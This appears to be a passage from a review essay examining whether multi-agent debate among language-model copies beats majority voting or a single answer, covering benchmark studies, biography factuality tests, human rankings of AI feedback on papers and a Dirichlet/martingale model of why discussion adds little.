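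The results in *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) are slightly more favorable to debate. Li's group ran Du's method with five models on 500 MMLU questions, and it beat a vote over five answers with every model, by between 0.4 and 2 points. Each lead is small enough to be chance, though the fact that all five favor debate is some evidence for it. Debate also generated at least six answers, compared with five for the vote. Li's group concludes that debate helps less with knowledge than with reasoning, but their text-only results are more mixed. Compared with one chain-of-thought answer, debate gained an average of 1 point on MMLU, 3 on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 4 on MMLU-Pro, which they also classify as a test of knowledge.

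MMLU is an imperfect test of factual recall. For example, one of the two MMLU questions that Du's group prints is a puzzle about numbers on the faces of a cube.

For a biography, an equal-budget baseline needs some way to combine nine texts without letting the model copies that wrote them read each other's work. One option is to have a model check each biography's claims against the other eight and choose the biography with the most support. Another is to keep only the claims that appear in, say, at least five of the nine biographies and have the model write them up. Either method would remove many random errors, which is most of what Du's group thinks debate does, but would keep false claims the model had learned. A fair test would count the extra computation both need for the comparisons. If debate couldn't beat these methods, the discussion would be adding nothing beyond the comparison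 of independent drafts.

### Nine separate biographies against a debate

Ferreira and colleagues repeated the biography task for 40 computer scientists, with a different equal-budget baseline from those above. Three copies of a model each wrote a biography and revised it twice, producing nine versions per scientist. For the baseline, the same model wrote nine biographies independently. The researchers split the biographies into single claims, and three other language models marked each claim as supported by a reference article, contradicted by it or impossible to verify. The score, claim precision, is the share of supported claims among those marked as supported or contradicted.

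Averaged over the 23 models, a single biography scored 54.6%, debate 55.6% and the nine independent biographies 64.6%. Debate's one-point lead over a single biography comes from one model, Ministral-3-8B, which gained 24.5 points. The average gain of the other 22 was zero. The nine independent biographies scored higher than debate for 21 of the 23 models, and debate led by less than half a point for the other two.

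The baseline that appears to beat debate so heavily is odd. Ferreira's group pooled all the claims from the nine biographies and scored the pool, without selecting the best biography or voting on claims. This removes no false claims, so one would expect the pool to be about as accurate as a typical biography, yet it scored 10 points higher than the single biography. The researchers attribute 2 of the 10 points to varying the temperature and 8 to having more biographies, partly because eight of the models happened to write an unrepresentative single biography. If so, 54.6% is too low a figure for one copy, and debate's small lead over it is even weaker evidence for debate.

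They consider the comparison with debate more reliable because the debate score pools three biographies for each person. It probably is, but part of the 9-point gap may come from the pooling. It's safer to conclude that debate didn't help these models write more accurate biographies than to conclude that it made them 9 points worse.

The results also show that a model can raise its precision by writing less. LFM2.5-1.2B, one of the smallest models in the study, had the highest score for a single biography, 87.3%, while Llama-4-Scout, with about 90 times as many parameters, scored 69.9%. Ferreira's group attributes this partly to refusals. In some runs, LFM models declined to write about as many as 10 of the 40 people, and the judges could only mark what the models wrote.

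The results also depend on which model judges the claims. The panel consisted of one model from Google and two from OpenAI. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The two OpenAI models, one six times the size of the other, scored 0.76 with each other but only about 0.57 with Google's, which was more lenient. Du's group had raised its MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2% by telling the copies to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. When Ferreira's group gave its debaters different personas, precision on biographies fell by 7.4 points according to the Google judge, but there was no penalty according to either OpenAI judge. In Du's experiment, ChatGPT judged biographies that ChatGPT had written. A model that has learned a false fact may well accept it when judging, although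 in that test ChatGPT was given the reference fact.

### Human judges of written feedback

In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (July 2026) asked the researchers behind 44 meta-analyses in economics (papers that combine the results of many earlier studies) to rank three AI-written reports on their own paper by how useful each was for improving it. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model. The other two came from debate systems, mad-research and paper-workshop, which Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. They preregistered their plan, held all the reports to the same length and template, and hid which system had written each one.

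On average, the authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked the three reports from 1 to 3 without ties, the average places would be about 1.6 for the single pass and a little over 2 for each debate system. The unequal budgets favored debate, since paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass. Havranek and Irsova's answer to whether debate improves such feedback is "Probably not, at least for meta-analyses in economics."

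Havranek and Irsova also had language models rank the reports, and the results differed from the authors' rankings. Gemini, the only judge whose model family had written none of the reports, ranked paper-workshop first. Authors who remembered the referee report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last, while in a separate exercise three AI judges almost always ranked the real referee report last. Havranek and Irsova take this as a warning against using an AI judge in place of the author.

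The study doesn't measure whether the reports were accurate. Authors may prefer a report because it's gentle or easy to act on, and these papers were already finished, so the most serious mistakes may already have been fixed. The authors might also have preferred reports from a better debate system. But they know their own papers far better than any judge in the biography experiments knew the scientists, and they found the extra discussion less useful than one model's first attempt.

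## Benchmarks of many debate methods against one model

The experiments described so far mostly tested Du's protocol. By late 2023 there were several others, with judges, personas and devil's advocates, and the evidence for each came mostly from its inventors. Since then a handful of studies have run many methods on the same questions with the same models. Most find that debate does no better than voting. Their results differ on how debate compares with a single careful answer, and a few find settings in which debate comes out ahead.

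### Two early comparisons on GPT-3.5

The first two broad comparisons are dated, since both ran on versions of GPT-3.5. In *Should we be going MAD?*, first posted in November 2023, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) tested seven ways of answering multiple-choice questions. Three were debates: Du's method; ChatEval, in which agents take turns and see what the others have said; and Liang's method, in which an "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" contradicts it and a judge chooses. The others included a single answer, self-consistency and Medprompt, which shows the model worked examples and takes a vote over its answers with the options in different orders.

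The researchers tried many settings for each method, varying the prompts and the numbers of agents and rounds, and reported the best result. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Du's method reached 64% and self-consistency 60%. On MMLU's medical questions, self-consistency reached 78% and Du's method 73%. On the other five test sets, the two methods scored within 3 points of each other. Medprompt did best overall and cost less than the debates.

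Comparing best scores favors methods with many settings to try, because the experimenter picks the best setting after seeing the results. So Smit's group also chose each method's settings on two test sets and then scored it on a third set of the same kind. On the medical sets, every method except Liang's beat a single answer, and self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest. On the non-medical sets, a single answer beat everything except self-consistency and Liang's method.

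Smit and colleagues concluded that debate may not be inherently worse than the alternatives, but is more sensitive to its settings and harder to tune. For example, Liang's method improved greatly once they changed how much its agents were supposed to agree. This is a fair defense of debate as a research idea, but it is less help to someone with a new kind of question, who has to choose the settings before knowing the answers.

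They also measured how much the discussion improved on the first agent's opening answer. Accuracy rose a lot with Du's method, rose a little with ChatEval, and fell with Liang's. The methods ended up with similar scores, so Du's agents had probably started from worse answers, and a large gain during a debate can reflect a poor start.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a better prompt could replace discussion among agents. They ran ChatGPT-3.5 on 100 problems from GSM8K, 100 commonsense questions and 460 logic problems, in which the model decides from a set of premises whether a statement is true, false or unknown. They compared one agent answering alone with several agents discussing the question, each with and without a worked example in the prompt. The example for the logic problems labeled each premise and cited the labels at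 every step.

Without the worked example, the single agent averaged 67.4% over the three sets and Du's debate between three copies averaged 71.7%. With it, the single agent scored 75.6% and the debate 73.9%. A new group-discussion method that Wang's team designed also beat the single agent without the example, at 70.8%, and trailed it with the example, at 74.5%. Adding one worked example raised the single agent's score by 8 points, about twice what discussion had added, and required a longer prompt instead of several extra answers.

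The differences of a point or two are noise, because two of the three sets had only 100 questions. The evidence is stronger that debate lost its lead once the prompt was good. Wang's group did tailor the single agent's prompt to the tasks by hand, as later critics objected, but the debating agents got the same prompt and gained less from it.

### Five methods, nine test sets and four models

The most thorough of these comparisons is *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, February 2025), later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. It begins by criticizing the existing evidence. Papers proposing new debate methods had hardly any test sets in common, and some used new question sets of their own that they never fully released. Many compared debate only with a model asked for a direct answer, leaving out step-by-step reasoning and rival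 debate methods. Most used only proprietary models, and few reported how many tokens a debate used.

Zhang's group ran five methods from their authors' released code: Du's, Liang's, ChatEval, Exchange-of-Thought and AgentVerse. In Exchange-of-Thought, three agents play high-school students with different strengths and see one another's solutions with confidence scores. In AgentVerse, one agent recruits experts suited to the question, one expert solves it, others criticize the solution, and an evaluator decides whether to run another round. The researchers adjusted the methods to use about six model calls per question.

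The nine test sets covered general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and the four models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, which made 36 combinations. For each one, the researchers ran every method three times and tested whether its average differed from that of a single chain-of-thought answer by more than chance. Du's method, Exchange-of-Thought, ChatEval and AgentVerse each beat the single answer in roughly 15% of combinations, or about five. Liang's method never did. The remaining comparisons were ties or losses, and ChatEval lost least often. The methods did relatively well in mathematics and badly in programming.

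The published scores also allow a cruder count, which ignores statistical significance but includes the comparison with self-consistency. For Du's method it comes out as follows. (Self-consistency has only seven test sets because programs can't be matched for a vote.)

| Model | Du's debate against one chain-of-thought answer | Du's debate against self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 ahead, 1 tied, 6 behind | 1 ahead, 6 behind |
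| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 ahead, 5 behind | 0 ahead, 7 behind |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3 ahead, 6 behind | 0 ahead, 7 behind |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5 ahead, 4 behind | 6 ahead, 1 behind |

Voting beat debate almost every time with three of the models, but with the larger Llama, debate beat voting on six of seven test sets. Some of debate's advantage there may come from a faulty voting baseline. On GSM8K, the larger Llama scored 92.1% with a single chain-of-thought answer but only 83.2% with a vote over several such answers, and voting shouldn't lower a model's score by nine points on problems it usually gets right.

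The comparison with a single chain-of-thought answer is also flawed, but this flaw puts debate at a disadvantage. The prompt for multiple-choice questions ended with "The answer is", which encourages the model to choose immediately. The chain-of-thought baseline told the model to think step by step. Du's method and ChatEval, as Zhang's group ran them, did not, so their agents discussed answers they had reached with little reasoning.

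In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues prompted the GPT-4o-mini copies in Du's debate to reason step by step. The debate's score on MMLU rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, and it beat a single chain-of-thought answer on eight of the nine datasets. It still trailed self-consistency on five of seven, though mostly by a percentage point or less. The study's main finding, that debate usually fails to beat one step-by-step answer, therefore depends heavily on the prompt, but its finding that debate fails to beat self-consistency still holds.

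Adding rounds or agents rarely helped. Zhang's group increased rounds from 2 to 4 and agents from 3 to 9 on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. At every number of rounds tested, Du's method scored below a single chain-of-thought answer on MMLU and HumanEval and above it on GSM8K. The one clear exception was Exchange-of-Thought on GSM8K, which kept improving as agents were added and eventually passed the single answer. Self-consistency improved steadily as it used more tokens, while the debate methods either stopped improving or stayed below self-consistency with a similar number of tokens.

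With the small Llama, AgentVerse scored 13% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, and 5% on GSM8K, where the same model alone scored 80%. A score below guessing is probably due to a mechanical failure, such as agents not answering in the required form, rather than to the debate itself. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentVerse had the highest score of any method on HumanEval, 85.6%, but it was the only one allowed to run its programs and read the results.

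One transcript shows a weakness in having every copy revise at once. Three copies answered a commonsense question about what someone having fun feels. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading one another's answers, the two switched to "laughter" and the one switched to "pleasure", each explaining that it had taken the others' views into account. The majority answer changed even though no copy had offered much of an argument.

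Zhang's group also suspects that the tests contain few questions where debate could help. Many questions need a single piece of knowledge, such as the spin of a nitrogen atom's electrons, and agents that lack it can't supply it by talking. The group found better results when the agents in a debate were different models.

### Thirteen test sets, six of them with pictures

M3MAD-Bench, the 2026 benchmark whose MMLU results appeared above, covers seven text sets and six that combine text and images. Li and colleagues tested nine models, five on each kind of material, with GPT-4o-mini doing both. They compared three debate methods with single answers and with a vote over five. Du's method and DMAD are cooperative. DMAD gives each agent a different way of reasoning, such as writing a program or first stating a general principle. The adversarial method is Liang's, in which one agent has to oppose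 the other. Averaging each method's scores over the five models gives these percentages:

| Method | Text sets | Image sets |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 60.2 | 41.5 |
| One chain-of-thought answer | 60.2 | 38.1 |
| Vote over five answers | 61.6 | 39.6 |
| Du's debate | 62.2 | 43.4 |
| DMAD | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Liang's adversarial debate | 52.9 | 37.4 |

On text, Du's debate beat the vote by 0.6 points on average, while generating at least one more answer per question and reading much more text. On images it led by almost 4 points, but much of that lead comes from PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered every model's score on PathVQA, in one case from 39.6% to 14.4%, and this also lowered the vote's score because the vote was over step-by-step answers. Without PathVQA, debate's lead over the vote on images shrinks to about 2 points.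 On PathVQA itself, only one of the five models did better debating than answering directly.

Li's group also cites a rise from 40.2% to 54.2% on a set of visual puzzles as evidence that debate helps with reasoning. The 54.2 is probably a misprint, because the average printed for that row is correct only if the score was 45.2. The gain would then be 5 points instead of 14.

The adversarial method did badly, especially with weak models. The smallest Llama averaged 51.0% on text when it answered directly and 38.2% when one of its copies had to play devil's advocate. Li's group suggests that forced disagreement introduces conflicting arguments that weaker models can't sort out. The 2018 proposal has a different aim, so these results don't test it.

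The group also read 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer and sorted them by cause of failure. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions, which the researchers call "collective delusion". In 17, a right answer came up during the debate but the final selection step did not pick it. In the rest, a correct agent gave in to an incorrect consensus, or the discussion degenerated into repetition.

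The 65 cases of collective delusion do not show that debate caused the errors, because copies that shared a mistake from the start would also have got the answer wrong by voting. They do show that these debates rarely failed because the copies could not agree. Only about one failure in six contained a right answer that the last step had overlooked, which limits how much a better method of choosing the final answer could help.

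### When the model can reason by itself

Most of these experiments used models that answer at once or reason only when the prompt asks them to. Many newer models can reason at length before answering, which makes a single model a stronger baseline for debate. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, tested Pangu-7B, a small open model whose reasoning mode can be switched off. They compared single answers with four multi-agent designs, three of which appear here. In the "reflection" design, one agent answers and another criticizes and rewrites the answer. The debates ran with the reasoning mode off, and the last column shows a single answer with it on. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

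| Test set | One answer | Cooperative debate | Adversarial debate | Reflection | One answer, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 61.7 | 62.1 | 48.4 | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 86.9 | 90.3 | 82.5 | 91.8 | 90.0 |
| HumanEval | 84.2 | 85.4 | 78.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |

Cooperative debate scored higher than a direct answer on all three sets, but on HumanEval it solved just 2 more of the 164 problems. The reasoning mode alone did about as well as debate on the science questions and much better on the programming problems. With the reasoning mode on, debate added 1.5 points on the science questions, and reflection lowered the HumanEval score by 4.3 points.

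Reflection's success with the mode off is surprising, given how badly self-revision did in Huang's experiments. Reflection probably helped because the model had skipped its reasoning the first time, and the critique gave it a chance to reason. This fits the HumanEval results, where reflection helped with the mode off but hurt when the model had already reasoned.

Li, Yu and colleagues also counted tokens on the science questions. Cooperative debate scored about as well as reflection but used many more tokens on average, and a few debates ran to around 70,000. Failures were concentrated among the questions that used the most tokens, so a long discussion usually meant the model was stuck. The study has no majority-vote baseline, which is a serious gap, and Li, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that results from one 7-billion-parameter model may not carry over to others.

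### Budgets at which debate comes out ahead

The best evidence for debate in this group of studies comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, by Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) at the University of Göttingen. They argue that Huang's comparison was too narrow, and they varied the numbers of agents and rounds to find the best accuracy at each level of computation, up to about 20 times what a single chain-of-thought answer uses. Their main test used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro.

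A single answer scored 64.3%. Self-consistency rose to 68.7% with ten samples and then leveled off. Debate reached 70.0% with four agents and two rounds. Mixture-of-agents scored highest, at 71.4%. In this method, several copies of the model answer, a new set of copies reads those answers and writes improved ones, and after some repetitions a last copy writes the final answer. It differs from debate mainly in that no copy keeps a history of earlier steps, so its input doesn't grow from one step to the next.

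Wunderlich and colleagues give practical advice on how to allocate computation in debate. Adding agents helped up to four agents and hurt beyond that. Adding rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more. Debate was more efficient than voting only when there were more agents than rounds. Extra computation of any kind helped most on questions the model usually got wrong. On questions it solved less than a quarter of the time, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4% at the highest compute budgets, compared with a gain of about 2 points on easy ones. The gain on hard questions is averaged over all the methods, so it doesn't show whether debate in particular suits them.

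Debate's lead over the vote is 1.3 points, or 13 questions out of 1,000. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1000 + 0.69 × 0.31 / 1000) ≈ 2.1 points

if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Answering the same questions reduces this somewhat, but the lead could easily be luck. The 2.7-point lead for mixture-of-agents is a little stronger. The selection also favors the multi-agent methods. The researchers took the highest score for each method on the same questions, and debate has two numbers to vary, agents and rounds, where self-consistency has one. *PACE*, a review of comparisons with matched budgets, treats this as an exception. *PACE* (2026) describes it as "the sole positive exception".

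In other matched-budget studies from 2026, voting did better than debate or about as well. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compares debate with self-consistency at equal token budgets across 980 combinations of settings. Self-consistency did at least as well in 93% of them. Debate was significantly better in only 0.5%, or about five, which could happen by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The proposed explanation is that a voting copy can use its entire budget for reasoning, while a debating copy has to use part of it for reading. Debate's disadvantage was largest at small token budgets and nearly vanished at large ones.

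*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), a study of open models with the same cap on computation for each method, reports that debate slightly outperformed voting on average, with many individual gains and losses canceling out. In the 23-model experiment described earlier, Ferreira and colleagues found no difference between debate and a vote of equal size on arithmetic or GSM8K, but the vote scored 2.3 points higher on commonsense questions. They also varied the number of rounds with ten mixed teams of models. Accuracy rose from 84.6% with one round to 87.2% with two, then stayed flat through five.

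### Why the verdicts differ

The same model on the same test can make debate look good or bad depending on what the researchers compare it with. Both Zhang's group and the M3MAD-Bench group ran GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, with these results:

| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 65.3 | 82.2 |
| One chain-of-thought answer | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Majority vote | 82.1 | 80.8 |
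| Du's debate | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| Du's debate with step-by-step prompts | 84.1 | n/a |

The score for a "direct answer" differs by 17 points between the two studies. Zhang's prompt pushed the model to choose immediately, while the M3MAD-Bench prompt presumably left it free to reason first, since asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference there. In Zhang's study, debate scores 9 points higher than a direct answer but 6 points lower than a chain-of-thought answer. In M3MAD-Bench, it scores about the same as a single answer with either prompt. Early papers on debate often used a direct answer as the baseline, and Zhang's group also found that debate usually beats that baseline. With GPT-4o-mini, the five methods did so in 34 of 45 comparisons.

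Different set-ups also shift whole sets of scores. Llama 3.1 70B scored 53.9% on MMLU-Pro with one chain-of-thought answer in Zhang's study and 64.3% in Wunderlich's. This gap is more than twice debate's lead over voting in either study, so only comparisons within one study mean much. Debate beat voting for this model and test in both studies, by 3.9 points in Zhang's and 1.3 in Wunderlich's. This is the most consistent evidence in these benchmarks of a case where debate helps, though Zhang's odd voting scores for the same model weaken it.

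How a benchmark tunes each method can bias the result in either direction. Zhang's group ran each method with the settings in its released code, which may understate the performance of a method that needs adjusting. Wunderlich's group searched for the best settings and reported scores on the same questions, which probably overstates performance. Smit's test on held-out sets is the fairest of the three designs, and there debate usually did no better than self-consistency. The debate message is also a setting, and it varies a lot. The message in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) asks each agent to "Listen carefully to other agents' solutions" and to explain how its thinking has changed, whereas the one in Exchange-of-Thought asks for a new solution with no comment on anyone else's.

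The comparison also depends on how a study measures computation. Counting answers leaves out the reading that debating copies do, while in a count of tokens that reading can make up most of the total. Wunderlich's group estimated computing time, including the time a chip takes to move the model's weights out of memory. A model has to fetch its weights again for every token it writes, but it can take in a long prompt in one pass, so reading should make up a much smaller share of computing time than of a token count. This may explain part of the disagreement with *Think More or Read More?*, where reading uses up the same budget as reasoning. Someone paying a commercial provider by the token and someone running their own hardware could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same experiment.

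None of these benchmarks included a frontier model from 2026. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, were among the strongest models tested. Smit's group mentions only informal trials with GPT-4, which gave similar results. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) ran debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their purpose was to work out when a debate should stop. Repeating the older benchmarks with such models would show little, because a vote over GPT-4o-mini's answers already gets 95.7% of GSM8K right. A useful test would need questions that a current model often gets wrong, and would compare debate with that model's own long reasoning and with a vote over several such attempts.

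## Voting before the discussion and voting after it

The benchmarks described so far compared finished methods, which makes it hard to tell which part of a debate produces its gains. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a majority vote over a panel's initial answers with a vote after the discussion. The difference between the two votes is the gain from exchanging answers, as distinct from the gain from having several of them. The paper also proposed a mathematical explanation of why discussion tends to contribute little.

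### Five copies on seven test sets

Each panel had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. Decentralized debate is Du's design. In sparse debate, each copy reads only its neighbours in a ring. In centralized debate, one agent collects the others' answers and writes an updated answer. Each debate ran for two, three or five rounds after the initial answers.

Choi's group used 100 arithmetic problems, 300 problems from GSM8K, and the MMLU questions on professional medicine (272) and formal logic (126). They also used 300 questions each from CommonSenseQA, HellaSwag (pick the most plausible continuation of a passage) and HH-RLHF (pick which of two replies a human rater preferred). The table gives the average accuracy across the seven sets.

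| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote over five initial answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Decentralized debate (2 / 3 / 5 rounds) | 73.8 / 71.1 / 70.5 | 69.3 / 67.9 / 67.6 |
| Sparse debate (2 / 3 / 5 rounds) | 73.3 / 72.2 / 71.6 | 69.9 / 67.9 / 67.5 |
| Centralized debate (2 / 3 / 5 rounds) | 65.5 / 66.1 / 66.7 | 60.9 / 60.5 / 56.7 |

Voting without discussion had the highest average for both models and used only five answers per question, compared with fifteen for a two-round decentralized debate. Longer decentralized and sparse debates did worse than shorter ones. The group writes that debate consistently beats a single answer, but for Qwen only three of the nine debates did so on average.

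Debate won on some test sets, which the averages don't show. The next table compares the initial vote with the best of the nine debates on each set. This comparison favors debate because the best debate is chosen after the results are known.

| Test set | Qwen: vote | Qwen: best debate | Llama: vote | Llama: best debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 81.3 |
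| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.3 | 81.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonSenseQA | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 75.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 48.7 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 54.0 |

With Qwen, the best debate beat the vote on five of the seven sets, but by only two to eight questions. On medicine and CommonSenseQA, all nine debates beat the vote. With Llama, debate won by one question on formal logic and by 13 on HH-RLHF, a two-option set on which both models score about as well as random guessing.

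Most of voting's advantage comes from the two mathematics sets, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Voting did much better than debate on those sets and about equally well on the five multiple-choice sets. On the multiple-choice sets, a two-round decentralized debate averaged 70.3% with Qwen and 64.7% with Llama, against 69.1% and 66.1% for voting. Voting used a third as many answers as debate.

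The mathematics result also depends on how a program reads the final answer from a model's reply. Choi's group told each copy to end with its answer in a fixed format. When they used the extraction method from Du's work instead, Qwen's GSM8K scores were 66.2% for one answer, 67.0% for the vote and 75.3% for a two-round debate. With the fixed format, the scores were 87.1%, 94.0% and 88.7%. The change turned an 8-point lead for debate into a 5-point lead for voting. This problem may not have affected Du's own ChatGPT scores much, because voting there beat a single answer by several points. But a study that reports a gain from debate should show that its program could read the answers the copies gave before debating.

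In the group's smaller checks, voting and the best debate scored within half a point of each other for Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K and HellaSwag. Three copies of GPT-4 gained at most 0.7 points from debate on any of four datasets. Qwen copies given personas such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% on the medical questions when debating and 82.4% when voting, a difference of five questions out of 272.

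### Beliefs as weights

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of a debating copy. For each question, the copy has a positive weight for every possible answer. If the weights are 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, the copy answers correctly with probability 3/5. Weights of 30 and 20 would give the same probability, but debate would change it less.

The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. A copy answers by drawing a set of answer probabilities from this distribution and then drawing an answer according to those probabilities. This is meant to capture both the model's uncertainty and the randomness of sampling.

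Before any discussion, the copies answer independently. This is a better assumption than it may seem. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, but on any single question they really are independent draws from the same probabilities. The group's first theorem says that a large enough panel will almost always vote for the answer that its copies give most often, and it assumes that this is the right answer. Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the runner-up, K the number of options, and N the number of copies. If N is greater than K/Δ², then

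P(vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

The bound is too loose to be much use for real panels. With two options and copies that are right 60% of the time, Δ is 0.2, so the theorem applies only to panels of more than 50. The group gives another bound, with no minimum panel size, for copies that are right more than half the time. For five copies at 60%, it guarantees that the vote is right at least 10% of the time, while the vote is actually right 68% of the time.

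The theorem about debate is the more interesting one. In the model, a copy that reads its peers' answers adds 1 to the weight of an option for each answer that chose it. Suppose five copies each start with weights (3, 2), and each then reads all five answers, including its own. Each answer is right with probability 0.6, so on average three are right, and the expected belief in the right answer is

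(3 + 5 × 0.6) / (5 + 5) = 6/10 = 0.6

In any one debate, the belief usually changes, rising to 0.8 if all five answers are right and falling to 0.5 if only two are. These changes cancel out on average, whatever the starting weights. If the weights add up to S and the belief is p, the expected belief after reading n answers is (pS + np)/(S + n), which equals p. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The group concludes that "majority vote does essentially all the work".

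The model works like Pólya's urn, an old puzzle in probability. An urn holds three red balls and two blue ones, and each time someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same color. The share of red balls drifts in a direction nobody can predict, and the draws add no information from outside the urn.

### From one copy's belief to the panel's vote

The theorem is about how likely one copy is to be right, whereas Choi's experiment scores a vote of five copies. The example shows how these can differ. Before the discussion, the vote is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, the chance that it is right depends on which answers the copies happened to read, and averages 66.7% over all the possibilities.

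So in the model, discussion makes the vote slightly worse even though each copy is as accurate as before. All five copies have read the same five answers, so if those happened to be mostly wrong, every copy becomes more likely to answer wrongly. When the copies are usually wrong, discussion makes the vote slightly better. If each starts with weights (2, 3) and is right 40% of the time, the vote is right 31.7% of the time before the discussion and 33.3% after it. In both cases, discussion adds noise, which weakens the effect of voting.

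That is why the theorem doesn't prove that debate can never beat a vote, although Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it that way in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. Their own results show a little of the pattern. They ran five-round debates with the same two small models, and debate usually lost to voting. But with both models it won on formal logic and GPQA, two of the hardest sets they used, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. Leads that small could be luck.

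The martingale also depends on copies answering in proportion to their weights. If every copy instead adopted the majority answer, each copy's accuracy would rise from 60% to 68% in one round without any copy following an argument, and the panel's vote wouldn't change. A rise in the copies' average accuracy during a debate is therefore weak evidence that they learned from one another's reasoning, unless it takes them above the accuracy of the initial vote.

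### Is the line really flat?

To test the theory, Choi and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of the five copies over five rounds of decentralized debate and called the lines essentially flat. Many are, such as Qwen's on CommonSenseQA (82.3% to 83.4%) and HellaSwag (79.0% to 78.7%). But on formal logic, the average accuracy of Qwen's copies fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%.

The starting points are a bigger problem. Qwen's line for arithmetic starts at 54.0%, but the reported accuracy of a single Qwen answer on the same set is 81.4%. If the line began with the initial answers, the two figures should nearly match, since both average five independent attempts. The line most likely begins after the first exchange, in which case the plot leaves out the step where the copies changed most. Qwen's copies would have lost about 27 points on arithmetic in that step, which is inconsistent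 with a martingale because its expected value stays constant. They would also have lost 10 points on GSM8K. Llama's copies would have lost 10 and 8 points on those sets, but gained 4 on CommonSenseQA and 6 on HH-RLHF.

The group also tested this more directly. They took the state of a sparse debate on formal logic, ran the next round five times from there, and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy before that round. In six such comparisons, the two differed by at most 2.3 points. This supports the theory better than the plot does, but it covers only one test set.

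Even a perfectly flat line wouldn't show that copies count their peers' answers, because copies that ignored one another would produce one too. Qian found nearly this behavior on political and social opinion questions, which have no right answer. Members of two- and three-model committees ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. In the two open models whose probabilities Qian could read, the probability of the option a member already held changed by 3 points or less after a peer pushed back. In Choi's model, a copy with weights (3, 2) would move much further after a few opposing answers. Choi's model would need very large weights to fit Qian's results.

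### What a useful discussion has to do

In Choi's model, discussion doesn't help because a right answer and a wrong one each add exactly 1. A copy doesn't check the working behind its peers' answers, and it treats them as fresh evidence although they come from the same probabilities as its own. Debate can help only if a right answer influences the copies more, on average, than a wrong one does. Adding rounds or copies doesn't achieve this, and neither does making the copies more willing to change their answers.

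A small advantage for right answers would be enough to make the vote after the discussion more accurate. If the five copies with weights (3, 2) add 2 for each right answer they read and still add 1 for each wrong one, a copy's expected belief after one round is about 0.68 instead of 0.6. The panel's vote is then right about 79% of the time, compared with 68% before the discussion.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the model in this direction. After reading its peers, a copy also adds weight from its own critique of their solutions. Suppose the critique adds 5 in total to the example above. If it splits that weight 3 to 2, as the copy's belief already did, the expected belief stays at 0.6. If it puts 4 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, the belief becomes

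(3 + 3 + 4) / (5 + 5 + 5) = 10/15 ≈ 0.67

If the critique keeps the same one-point advantage in later rounds, the belief rises by another 4 points in the second round and only 3 in the third, because the total weight keeps growing. The copies also become more alike as they read similar text, which makes their votes less independent. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason debates often improve for a round or two and then stall or decline.

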